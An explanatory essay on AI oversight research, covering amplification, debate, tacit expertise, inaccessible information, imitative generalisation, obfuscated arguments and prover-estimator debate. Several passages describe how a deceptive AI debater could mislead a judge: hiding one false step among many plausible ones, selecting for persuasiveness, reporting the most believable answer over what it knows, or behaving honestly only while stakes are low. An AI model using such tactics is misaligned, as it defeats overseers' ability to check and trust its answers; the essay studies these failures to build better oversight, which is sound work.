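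In another discussion, Christiano answers the calculus example more directly. He claims that if people can put an idea in formal terms, they can divide it among many people. One person could keep track of constraint A and another of constraint B, while a third works with "the theory that satisfies both". Intuition lets one person quickly reach conclusions that the group would reach slowly by following the formal rules. Christiano admits that people who only manipulate symbols may not notice that the theory they are working with is pursuing some harmful goal. He hopes they could also split up the task of checking for this.

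Someone else in that discussion doubted that scientific work can be divided this way. A scientist might need a week to absorb what others had found, and would then have no time to add anything before a replacement started reading. Lines of work may also inform each other, as when a Go player learns something from one sequence of moves that helps judge another. Christiano answered that the tree can be extremely wasteful, since the trained model never has to run all of it. If work in one branch depends on a lesson from another, it can repeat that other branch's work from the beginning. He said it was still an open question whether the state of a hard scientific problem can be spread over many people, and he asked for examples of knowledge that could not be divided this way.

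In MIRI's exchange, Yudkowsky also raises a limit on what amplification can achieve. He imagines a neural network that gets somewhat better at Go if it runs for longer, but not indefinitely. Training another network to predict its later thoughts saves time, but it won't produce a better player than the first network would eventually become. Christiano agrees that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He expects that people would eventually reach good enough answers even if each had only a short time.

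### When the debaters know the whole problem

Debate avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to assemble the answer from the work of people who each know very little. In the laser example, suppose Alice claims that the original design will work. She correctly says that the laser fires 1,000 pulses per second, that the software needs 200 pulses per reading and that the customer wants ten readings per second. Bob, who knows the whole design, points out that these facts don't support her conclusion, because ten readings would take 2,000 pulses. The judge can check this with one multiplication. If Alice had proposed the algorithm that needs 80 pulses, the judge could check that just as easily without having thought of changing the algorithm.

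A reader of Harth's posts compared factored cognition to presenting a report at a meeting and then leaving the room. If somebody later suggests an idea the presenter has already tried without success, the presenter isn't there to say so. The reader thinks much of human understanding depends on knowledge that sits unused until something makes it relevant. A debater is present for the whole debate and can object at any point. Debate also avoids the car dealership's problem, because a debater that has read both the advertisements and the stock list doesn't need two departments to talk to each other.

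Hessian-free optimisation is also less of a problem for debate, because one system could invent and defend it. Alice might show that a network trained this way reached a given error in fewer steps, and a judge who knows only arithmetic could compare the step counts. This would show that the method works on that network, but to decide whether a design that uses it is safe, the judge would need to know what the design does. Bob would have to explain any danger in terms the judge can follow.

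The problem of persuasive messages takes a different form in debate. There is no long chain of people passing messages upwards, but training rewards debaters for whatever wins over the judge, which selects for persuasiveness much more directly than Wentworth's tree does. The protection comes from an opponent with the same training and a reason to expose false claims. It therefore depends on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute, and doesn't require shared goals.

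Debate also weakens Wentworth's premise about the one subproblem that people can't split. The debaters can solve such a subproblem any way they like, as long as they can then argue for the answer in steps that the judge can check. They may also find an argument that avoids the subproblem. But if every good argument depends on a step that the judge can't assess, a dishonest opponent will steer the debate to that step.

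### Juries, lawyers and business owners

Wentworth has a separate objection to debate, which he compares to an "Extremely Long Jury Trial". The lawyers are superintelligent, and their arguments are too long for anyone to read in full, so each lawyer points the jury to holes in the other's case. Wentworth treats this as obviously absurd because of his view of juries, but gives no further argument and no figures on how often juries are wrong.

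The comparison to a jury trial is fair in one respect, since ordinary people make the final decision while skilled advocates try to sway them. But a trial can go wrong because one side has a much better lawyer, or because nobody in the courtroom knows the crucial facts, and neither problem has to arise when two well-informed copies of one model debate. However, a debate judge sees only one line of a much larger argument, whereas jurors normally hear the whole case.

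A second comparison concerns knowledge that the debaters may not have. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed experiments, known as sandwiching, in which people who lack expertise work with a knowledgeable model and try to do as well as experts. Wentworth thinks everyday business already shows how these experiments will turn out. A business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract knows roughly what they want but not much about law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. Wentworth expects an owner who is also a contract expert to usually get a much better contract. He has seen the same thing with product designers who can't program and mortgage customers who don't understand mortgages. He says people have had strong financial reasons to solve this problem for centuries and still have no good general solution.

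One commenter replied that sandwiching is better understood as a way to test any oversight method, whether or not the method splits up the problem. Another thought the lawyer example was about the difficulty of moving information between human brains, which may not apply much to advanced AI. Even so, the example shows a gap in the idea that each debater has the whole picture, because some of the relevant information is in the judge's head.

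Suppose a baker is deciding whether to sign a supply contract. Under clause 14, the contract can't pass to a new owner. The baker hopes to sell the bakery in two years but hasn't told anyone, because it didn't seem relevant. Her lawyer sees nothing unusual in the clause and recommends signing. In a debate, a second lawyer has a reason to look for problems and might point out that the clause would make the bakery harder to sell. The baker would see why this matters to her. The second lawyer doesn't need to know about her plan, only that owners sometimes sell. But if the second lawyer objects to the price of flour instead, the baker may never notice clause 14. Under the basic rules of debate, only the debaters make statements, so she can't raise the subject herself.

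### A true step whose meaning lies elsewhere

The judge may also check a step correctly and still not understand what it means for the rest of the argument. An example from Yudkowsky shows how this could happen, though he uses it to make a point about training. An AI system writes a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory in a way that sends out mobile phone signals. Anyone can test whether the program solves the puzzle, but it's much harder to show that it does nothing else.

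Suppose Alice claims that the program is harmless, and the debate narrows to a line that writes a number to memory. The judge sees that the line does what Alice says, and it looks innocent because every program writes to memory. The danger is that thousands of such writes are timed so that the memory chips give off a radio signal. If Bob knows about the signal, he can ask for a radio receiver next to the computer, and the judge can then check one measurement. Without such a test, Bob has to explain how the writes fit together and how memory chips give off radio waves, and the judge has to follow him.

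Debate can therefore work with scattered context when the opponent can condense it. In the laser design, Bob needed only a multiplication to do this. Ought's experts often could not condense the context in a film review, partly because their rebuttals had to be brief quotations.

The outcome is less clear when the context can't be made short. The engineer found that users sometimes need something different from what the team had assumed. In the laser example, the signed specification requires ten readings per second, and a judge who checks it will accept that figure. But the device might be for a warehouse vehicle that must stop before it hits anyone. At 1.4 metres per second, the vehicle moves 14 centimetres between readings, or 35 centimetres if the device takes only four readings per second. Whether 35 centimetres is safe depends on the brakes, the floor, the weight of the load and how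 suddenly people step out from behind the shelves.

Bob can state any of these facts in a sentence, and the judge can probably weigh four of them. If the answer depends on several hundred, Bob has to choose a few. Alice can then say that he picked the ones that suit him, and the judge can't tell whether she is right without looking at many of the others.

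## The objection from expertise that cannot be put into words

Bob could at least state each of his several hundred facts about the warehouse vehicle. An experienced safety inspector might watch the same vehicle for ten minutes, predict that it will hit somebody, and be unable to say why. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, meaning knowledge that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. It leads to a simple argument against the debate version of the factored cognition hypothesis:

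1. Some expert judgments are reliable.
2. The experts cannot fully state their grounds for these judgments.
3. The judge in a debate can check only what somebody states.
4. Therefore, some correct answers have no claim tree that the judge can check.

The conclusion does not quite follow. The premises show only that nobody can turn the expert's own grounds into a claim tree. There might be a different argument for the same answer, made entirely of steps the judge can check. A critic has to add the premise that no such argument exists for some questions.

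### Knowing more than one can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, starts *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier article *Tacit Knowing* (1962) points out that a cyclist may not know how they keep their balance, or may be quite wrong about it, and still ride perfectly well. People recognise faces in the same way. Any description of a friend would fit millions of other people, but we can pick the friend out at a glance. The British police used a file of 550 facial features to build a likeness from a witness's memory, and even then the picture was only one clue among others.

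Polanyi explains this by distinguishing what we attend to from what we rely on. When we recognise a face, we attend to the whole face and rely on its features without noticing most of them. If we attend to one feature by itself, it looks different and stops working as a clue. He suggests repeating the word "table" twenty times while listening to the sound, until the word loses its meaning. This is a problem for claim trees because each leaf isolates a single feature, and a judge who sees only the corner of a friend's mouth may not recognise it.

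Research on chess found something similar in a purely intellectual skill. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reviews this work. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts who use it well, such as fire commanders. They report that grandmasters in Adriaan de Groot's studies quickly saw the most promising moves, while mediocre players often never considered the best ones. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which is more than any debater could go through with a judge.

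Harth describes much the same thing from his own experience. When he works on a hard problem, he can choose which subquestion to think about, but then he mostly waits for an explanation to appear. He says neither debate nor HCH can break this last step down further.

Sometimes, though, experts can explain their judgments once someone asks them in the right way. Kahneman and Klein give the example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers then asked them about particular incidents and compiled a list of signs. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and built a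 training programme around the signs. A debater could now put those signs in a claim tree.

Polanyi accepts that people can replace some tacit knowledge with explicit reasoning by studying its parts. But he thinks the result is always incomplete, because someone who has learned every separate movement of a skill still has to discover the knack of combining them. A list of signs is similarly incomplete if it doesn't show how much each sign should count for a particular infant.

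### Two hundred weak clues

The weighing can be the hardest part to check, even when every clue has a name. Suppose Alice, an AI system trained on recordings of engines, claims that a certain engine will fail within a month. She relies on 200 features of its sound. Each has a likelihood ratio of 1.05, which means that it turns up 1.05 times as often in engines that are about to fail as in engines that aren't. For someone who starts with even odds, one such clue raises the probability of failure to 1.05/2.05, or 51.2 percent. If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply:

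1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,300

Together they make the odds about 17,300 to 1 that the engine will fail, so Alice is right to be almost certain.

Bob claims that the sounds mean nothing. If the debate narrows to a single clue, the judge has to decide whether it raises the probability to 51.2 percent or leaves it at 50. Nobody can judge so small a difference by intuition, whereas anyone could read the tick in a box that was the last leaf of the debate over the heater reports. The judge could look at past engines, but to detect the difference by the usual standards of an experiment, they would need about 13,000 engines with that clue, from a collection in which half of the engines failed.

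Rating all 200 clues instead doesn't help if the judge makes the same small error on each of them.

| Judge's rating of each clue | Combined odds of failure |
|---|---|
| 52.22%, one point too high | About 50 million to 1 |
| 51.22%, correct | About 17,300 to 1 |
| 50.22%, one point too low | About 6 to 1 |
| 49.22%, two points too low | About 500 to 1 against |

A judge who is consistently two points too low becomes almost sure of the wrong answer. Errors in both directions do much less harm because they mostly cancel over 200 clues. But a judge who sees only one clue doesn't benefit from this, and some errors do go consistently in one direction, such as the tendency of Ought's judges to believe the claims they read.

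The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent. If Alice has measured only 20 features, each in ten slightly different ways, the correct odds are 1.05²⁰, or less than 3 to 1. The judge would have to check how much the clues overlap as well as how strong they are. Experts can also mistake overlapping clues for independent ones. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on the consistency of their evidence rather than its quality, so weak, repetitive evidence can make them overconfident.

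They also point out that statistical methods beat people when clues are weak, because they are better at finding such clues and use them consistently. The engine is therefore a poor model of what a nurse or a chess master knows, and a better one of what a neural network might know after training on far more data than any person could study. This makes the objection more serious for debate, since the debaters are such networks.

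### Another argument for the same answer

An expert's inability to explain a judgment matters less if somebody can justify it in another way. In the forum post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu raised the case of Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician famous for sudden, unexplained insights. To be universal in Christiano's sense, HCH would have to be better informed than an AI theorem-prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu sees no reason to think that explicit, step-by-step reasoning could reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions.

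Zhu quotes a story in which a friend gave Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He said he knew the answer was a continued fraction the minute he heard the problem.

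The judge can check the answer for this street, n = 288 and x = 204, without such insight, because the numbers from 1 to 203 and the numbers from 205 to 288 both add up to 20,706. The general solution also has an ordinary derivation. The condition on the houses is equivalent to x² = n(n + 1)/2. Substituting m = 2n + 1 and y = 2x gives m² − 2y² = 1, an example of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions.

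One reply to Zhu argues that an experienced mathematician could see this connection within a minute, and that stories about Ramanujan exaggerate the mystery. In the best known story, G. H. Hardy remarks that his taxi's number, 1729, was dull, and Ramanujan replies that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. But Ramanujan had apparently written this down in a notebook years earlier. The reply cites the mathematician Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

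Zhu accepts that explicit reasoning is enough to verify Ramanujan's results and doubts only that it could have produced them. That is a problem for HCH but much less of one for debate. Debate struggles only when nobody has a proof yet. If Alice has Ramanujan's feel for which formulas are true, she may be right about a new one and have no argument for it except that her earlier guesses were right.

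Outside mathematics, a simple formula can sometimes replace an expert's judgment. Kahneman and Klein describe a study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones by their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out a formula that predicted the clinician's judgments from the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians were inconsistent. A judge could apply such a formula with a calculator, even if the clinicians couldn't explain their reasoning. But nothing in the formula shows why its weights are right, so the judge would be trusting it because of how often it has been right.

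### When a track record is enough

The judge can therefore check the expert's track record instead of her reasons. The claim "Alice was right about 960 of the last 1,000 engines" is a leaf like any other, and the judge can compare it with the repair records. If it matches them, the judge has good grounds for believing Alice about the next engine without understanding any of the 200 clues.

Long experience alone does not justify this kind of trust. Kahneman and Klein agree that skilled intuition develops only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid clues and the expert has been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Infants and burning buildings show early signs of trouble, which experienced nurses and fire commanders can learn to recognise. There are almost no such clues to the future price of a single stock or to long-range political events. In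 a study by Philip Tetlock, experts predicted such political events no better than untrained newspaper readers.

The same person may be reliable on one task and unreliable on another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. People don't reliably notice when they have moved from a task they are good at to one they aren't, because a mistaken intuition can feel exactly like a skilled one. The debate judge should therefore give no weight to how sure a debater sounds.

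Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was infecting the patients, but his record alone would have made him look brilliant.

An opponent is useful here. Bob might have watched the physician at work and told the judge about his hands. He might also point out that Alice's 1,000 engines were all diesels and that the engine in dispute is electric. They would then debate whether her record applies, which people can often settle with explicit arguments. A record is weakest as evidence about a system whose goal is to gain people's trust, since such a system might answer honestly only while the stakes are low.

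Many questions produce no record because nobody finds out the answer. In 2020 Christiano began calling the answers to such questions "inaccessible information". He counts information as accessible if people can check it directly, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. What a person will say next is accessible, unlike what they are thinking. A model that predicts someone's words very well probably represents their thoughts in some form, but there is no obvious way to extract a description of those thoughts from it.

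*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem by describing a world that has machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. People there train a neural network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead. Anyone can check the predictions against the sky, but even accurate predictions don't explain why the planets move as they do.

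People could try training the model to answer the other questions too. Christiano worries that a model that reports what it knows would do no better in this training than one that works out which answer its trainers would find most believable. The trainers can reward only what they can check, and the second policy is designed to pass whatever they check. In a debate, an honest Bob may know that Alice's believable answer is false, but if he can't put his reasons into words, he can only contradict her.

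For reasons like these, Christiano wrote that he did not find it very plausible that amplification or debate alone could align ever more capable systems. He knew of no other approach that did better on this problem, and still considered iterated amplification the best concrete plan available. He has also described the choice people would face if an AI system recommended a particle accelerator design for reasons in physics that nobody could follow. They could build it and see what happened, or they could reject every proposal they didn't understand and permanently give up many things the system could do for them.

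### Writing down what the data taught

Beth Barnes describes a possible way around this in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), based on work with Christiano at OpenAI. In imitative generalisation, the system helps produce notes on what a large body of data shows, and people use the notes to answer new questions themselves, so the system doesn't have to justify each answer.

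Her example is about recognising dog breeds. In the photographs that already have labels, every husky is standing on snow. In the ones that still need labels, some huskies are on grass. A network trained in the usual way may have learned that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", and it will then miss the dogs on grass. Imitative generalisation has four steps:

1. A search proposes written instructions, z, for recognising each breed.
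2. People judge how plausible z is in itself, and how likely each label would be if z were correct. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgment, so that the search can try far more instructions than people could read.
3. The search looks for the z with the highest value of log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where x is a photograph, y is its label, and P stands for the probabilities that people would give.
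4. People use the winning instructions to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

Suppose one set of instructions describes a husky as a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another describes it as a picture with white pixels at the bottom. Both fit the old photographs perfectly, so the sum over photographs is the same. If people think the fluffy-dog description is 1,000 times as plausible, the first term gives it the higher total, and people using those instructions will recognise a husky on grass.

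For the engine, z could be a table of the 200 sounds and their weights. The judge would no longer need to tell whether one clue is worth 1.05 or 1, because the search would choose weights that fit the past engines. People would contribute what they know about engines in general. They might find it implausible, for example, that a hum from one repair shop's microphone predicts failure. Because people answer the new questions from z alone, the system can't reach its answers by one method and then offer a pleasant explanation that doesn't describe that method.

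Barnes calls this a research proposal, not yet an algorithm. The notes might be far too long for a person to read, and she suggests that debate or amplification could help people find the relevant parts. A bigger difficulty is that some knowledge may take an unreasonable amount of effort to put into words. Everything a vision model knows about images would fill an enormous text. Diagrams would help people follow instructions about dogs, because people are good at seeing, but it is much less clear what would help them follow instructions about protein folding.

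The notes could also be a neural network with labelled parts. A blind person could then classify dogs by checking whether the detectors for fluffy coats and pointed ears were active, without working through the pixels. But the labels might be wrong. A snow detector mislabelled "husky detector" will work just as well on the old photographs, and people will catch the mistake only if they notice that it responds without any input from ears or fur. Imitative generalisation therefore still depends on people understanding what the system has learned, though they can do this once for a whole body of data rather than for every answer.

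### A sacrifice, a sentence and a research plan

Chess is the standard example of expertise that nobody can explain, yet it suits debate well. Suppose Alice recommends giving up a rook for a pawn. If she has seen a forced win, Bob can choose the defence he thinks is best, Alice can answer it, and after a few moves the judge sees checkmate. If she only feels that the rook will be worth it in the long run, she and Bob can play the game out. She never has to explain her feeling, because the rules of chess decide who won.

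A judge may be able to tell that an expert's idea is sound without seeing how it turns out. Kahneman and Klein say that Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, but that weaker players could see that an idea was sound once somebody led them through it. Those weaker players were still very strong, so this is only modest evidence about an ordinary judge.

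Shlegeris doubted that a relay of ten-minute turns could manage a French translation, but he thought his example was unfair because the job would take him a long time anyway without translation tools. In a debate, the debaters already know French, and what the judge knows matters more.

The French for "I miss you" is "tu me manques". A judge who knows no French and looks up each word will find "you", "me" and "miss", and may wrongly conclude that Alice has it backwards, even though every dictionary entry is correct. Alice could explain that in French the person who is missed is the subject of the verb, and show the judge a grammar book. When two translations are both correct but one is slightly stiff, she may have no rule to quote for preferring the other. The judge can still show both to ten French readers and ask which sounds more natural. The readers don't have to explain their preference,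 just as the human oracle in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model doesn't have to explain its answers.

This works because a reader can take in a whole sentence at once. Each page of a translated novel might read naturally while the narrator gradually loses the irony of the original. The readers would then have to compare two entire books, and the judge could no longer get the answer from one small question.

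A judgment about which research direction is promising is the hardest of the three to check. Buhl and colleagues expect that a researcher's taste may be difficult to defend step by step. A track record is also a hard way to earn trust in that taste, because a direction may take ten years to succeed or fail, so even an experienced research director has few results to show. Suppose 30 percent of directions succeed. A director who picks ten at random has about a 15 percent chance of seeing at least five succeed, so among 100 directors with no skill, about 15 will look impressive. If a famous director's approval brings in money and talented staff, a direction may also succeed because the director chose it, much as the physician's patients fell ill because he examined them.

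The director may be much better at smaller predictions, such as whether next month's experiment will work. Feedback on those is quick, and the judge can check hundreds of them. But a good record on experiments shows little about the ten-year question. Kahneman and Klein expect expertise to be "fractionated" in these conditions, meaning that a person can be skilled at some tasks in a field and not at others.

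People could train an AI system on the histories of thousands of past research projects, then test it on projects it had never seen. If it did well, the judge would have some reason to trust it about similar projects. But Bob could fairly object that the most valuable directions are often unlike any past project. The judge might then have to accept "nobody can tell yet" as the correct answer and fund a few small experiments before choosing.

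## When an argument breaks down but its flaw cannot be found

Even if a debater can put all her reasons into words and the judge can check each one, a false answer can still win if nobody knows which reason to check. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that this happened in debates between people. A dishonest debater could build what they called an obfuscated argument, which has many plausible steps and an error somewhere that neither side can find.

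### Physics debates between people

The debaters argued over physics problems, including ones about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Many of the first judges, hired online, were inattentive or reasoned poorly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. Such judges could follow an argument but were unlikely to already know the answer.

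Dishonest debaters found several ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers required both sides to state separate claims and objections, one of which became the subject of the next round. Others made true statements that together gave a false impression, so the honest debater was allowed to move the debate to which answer those statements supported. When a debater changed the meaning of a word halfway through, the opponent could question that debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. If the teammate understood the word differently, the judge would see the inconsistency.

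None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano thought a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had studied. To defend an answer, the debater looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both claims in the same way.

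A version in formal logic shows why this hides the error. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that is as likely to be true as false. Alice defends F with two claims:

- A is true.
- A implies F.

Because F is false, exactly one of the two claims, "A is true" and "A implies F", is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because a true statement can't imply a false one. If A is false, the first claim is false but the second is true, because in logic a false statement implies anything. Bob knows that F is false but doesn't know whether A is true, so he can't tell which claim to attack.

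If he attacks the first claim, Alice picks another uncertain statement, B. She claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. She can split the other claim in the same way with a statement C. There are now four claims. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be that one. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims.

### One false step in a thousand

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must be true for her conclusion to follow, and one is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong because he has worked out the right answer by another method, but that method doesn't tell him which step is false. He can honestly say only that each step is 99.9 percent likely to be true. If he has to pick one for the judge to check, he has a 999 in 1,000 chance of picking a true step, in which case Alice wins.

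The judge could decide to believe Bob whenever he says that there must be an error somewhere. But suppose Alice's conclusion is true, all 1,000 steps are correct, and Bob is lying. He can say exactly the same thing. A judge who starts out undecided between these two cases learns very little from checking steps:

| Steps checked, all found true | Probability that Alice's argument is sound |
|---|---|
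| 1 | 50.03% |
| 100 | 52.6% |
| 500 | 66.7% |
| 900 | 90.9% |

A judge who has time to check 900 of the 1,000 steps hardly needs a debate.

The judge also can't distrust arguments just because they are long, since honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out honest arguments for two of their problems as trees of statements. In one pair, each tree already had around 30 statements with less than half of it filled in. The biggest disagreement over any final statement was between probabilities of about 100 percent and 96 percent. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a statement, which they thought was probably too much to ask.

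An honest debater's suspicion of an argument may be tacit knowledge, such as the feeling a person gets from solving many physics problems that a certain approach will get messy. Barnes and Christiano think an expert's own reasons are often structured quite differently from any argument a layperson could check. An expert can therefore be justified in being 90 percent confident even when they can't find the mistake in an opponent's long argument.

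The debates are good evidence that people can run into this problem without looking for it, but weaker evidence of how often the flaws are impossible to find. The team had not systematically asked other experts to find the errors in the arguments, and all the examples came from physics.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

In computer science, it is sometimes easy to know that an argument is wrong but infeasible to find the mistake. For example, a computer can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. If p is an odd prime, then 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. But 2⁹⁰ leaves a remainder of 64 when divided by 91, so 91 can't be prime. This calculation doesn't give the factors of 91, which are 7 and 13. A more reliable method, the Miller–Rabin test, quickly recognises non-primes with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows an efficient way to factor such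 numbers on an ordinary computer.

Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, and supports this by stating that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The debater chooses X so that the smallest factor is about equally likely to be on either side. The opponent picks a half and the debater splits it again, until they reach a statement that one particular number does not divide RSA-2048. A judge with a computer can check this with one division.

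Every final statement in this argument is easy to check, and the conclusion would follow if they were all true. The honest debater knows that at least one of them is false, but a debater who could reliably pick the half that contains the factor could also factor RSA-2048.

This trick would probably not fool a judge. The honest debater can point out that factoring is much harder than checking the proof that a primality test works, so if nobody finds an error in that proof, there probably isn't one. Barnes and Christiano therefore offer RSA-2048 only as a simple illustration. They are more worried about arguments that look like ordinary honest work, and note that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years.

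The 2018 theorem about PSPACE relies on debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers in a much smaller class called MA. An answer is in this class if someone can write out a complete proof of it that is short enough for a fast randomized program to check. Doubly-efficient debate works within this limit by having a debater write out the whole argument.

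Amplification has a similar problem. A tree of subquestions can include some the model can't answer, and it may be impossible to tell a bad tree from a good one without expanding all of it. For debate, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a short debate might reach a different answer from the full tree of arguments.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

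*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the honest opponent has to do. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each step is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice, the prover, has to show that his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is. Alice gets a small reward if Bob's probability favours her answer.
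2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high or too low, and proposes subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. He may say that the truth of one depends on the truth of others.
4. The rules work out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compare the result with Bob's earlier figure. Alice gains if the difference is in the direction she predicted and loses if it is in the other direction.
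5. Alice picks the subclaim on which she thinks Bob is most wrong. It becomes the current claim, and they return to step 2.
6. In the last round, a person judges the current claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with the verdict.

Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so the final comparison with human judgment counts most.

Suppose Alice presents her 1,000-step argument in three rounds, each of which splits a claim into ten parts. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0. He says exactly one of its ten parts is false but he doesn't know which, so each is 90 percent likely to be true. Alice picks one, and Bob gives each of its ten parts a probability of 99 percent. In the next round, he gives each single step 99.9 percent. His probabilities are consistent from round to round, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

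She has to say whether 99.9 percent is too high or too low. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.001 in the 999 cases out of 1,000 where the step is true and loses 0.999 in the one case where it is false, so her average gain is zero. She doesn't know where the flaw is either, so hiding it no longer helps her.

This works only if Bob's probabilities depend on each other. If he had treated the ten parts as independent, the chance of all ten being true would have been 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent, and Alice could have caught him contradicting his original probability of 0.

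### The theorem

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published the protocol in June 2025. A revised version from July 2026 has three further authors, Chen, Li and Xun, who found and fixed an error in the main theorem. In the corrected version, d is the number of times Alice breaks down a claim during the debate, and ρ measures how sensitive her argument is to small errors. The theorem has two parts:

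- Completeness: if Alice is honest, knows the answer to every subclaim and has an argument with sensitivity at most ρ, she can earn an average of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any Bob, even one with unlimited computing power.
- Soundness: for every strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob who needs only a limited multiple of her computing power and keeps her average reward to at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here s is the share of questions that she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by doing more work.

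An Alice who is always right therefore earns more than one who is right 80 percent of the time, as long as η is small enough. The theorem also covers training in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then finds the best response to it. If the conditions for completeness fail on at most a small share ε of the questions, and training comes close enough to the best strategies for both debaters, Alice answers less than 5ε of the questions incorrectly, or less than 5 percent when ε is 1 percent.

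Completeness holds because Bob can't keep lying to the end without a penalty. Either his probabilities become truthful at some point, which contradicts what he said before, or they are still wrong when a person judges the last claim. An honest Alice gains in both cases, and the rising stakes make this gain larger than anything she lost earlier.

To prove soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct a Bob whose probabilities Alice can't tell apart from the truth. They start with uniform guesses and adjust them whenever Alice could detect an error. These adjustments require the correct answers, so nobody could run the procedure on a hard problem, as they acknowledge. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large, but training has to produce him some other way. His size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, one factor in the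 formula is 2³⁰, about a billion.

Bob must also be able to use whatever Alice knows. If she knows where the flaw is and he doesn't, she can exploit that. Irving said in an online discussion that the two debaters should be the same model or very similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or the information she was given.

### Stable and unstable arguments

The theorem requires that small errors about the subclaims cause only small errors about the claim they support. Suppose Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The argument is ρ-stable if his resulting probability for the main claim is always within ρε of the truth, however he makes the subclaims depend on each other.

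Suppose Alice claims that caffeine helps students learn and cites ten studies. Her conclusion stands as long as at least eight are sound. Bob gives each study a 2 percent chance of being unsound, so he expects 0.2 unsound studies on average. The conclusion fails only if at least three are unsound, and the chance of that is at most 0.2/3, or 6.7 percent. The argument is stable with ρ = 10/3.

If Alice instead gives a proof that needs all ten of its steps, a single false step makes it fail. Bob can assign each step a 2 percent chance of being false and say that no two are ever false together. The proof then has a 20 percent chance of failing, so ρ is 10.

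The difference grows over several rounds. Suppose Alice is right, and Bob dishonestly says that her main claim is certainly false. He wants to spread his doubt so thinly over the subclaims that the final comparison carries almost no penalty for him. The table shows the minimum doubt he must still express about the claim Alice picks in each round.

| Claim under debate | Alice needs all ten parts | Alice needs eight of ten parts |
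|---|---|---|
| Main claim | 100% | 100% |
| One of its ten parts | 10% | 30% |
| One of the ten parts of that part | 1% | 9% |
| Final statement | 0.1% | 2.7% |

Both trees have 1,000 final statements. With ρ = 10/3, honest Alice gains 0.0081 when Bob is honest too. If Bob lies about the argument that needs eight of ten parts, he loses at least 0.027 to her, so he does better by telling the truth. If he lies about the argument that needs all ten, he can lose only 0.001, so he does better by lying.

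The designers could protect the longer proof by setting ρ to 10, but Alice's reward for honesty would then be only 0.0001. She would have to learn to be honest from this difference in reward among payoffs as large as 1. A judge who checked one random step out of 1,000 would give a stronger signal.

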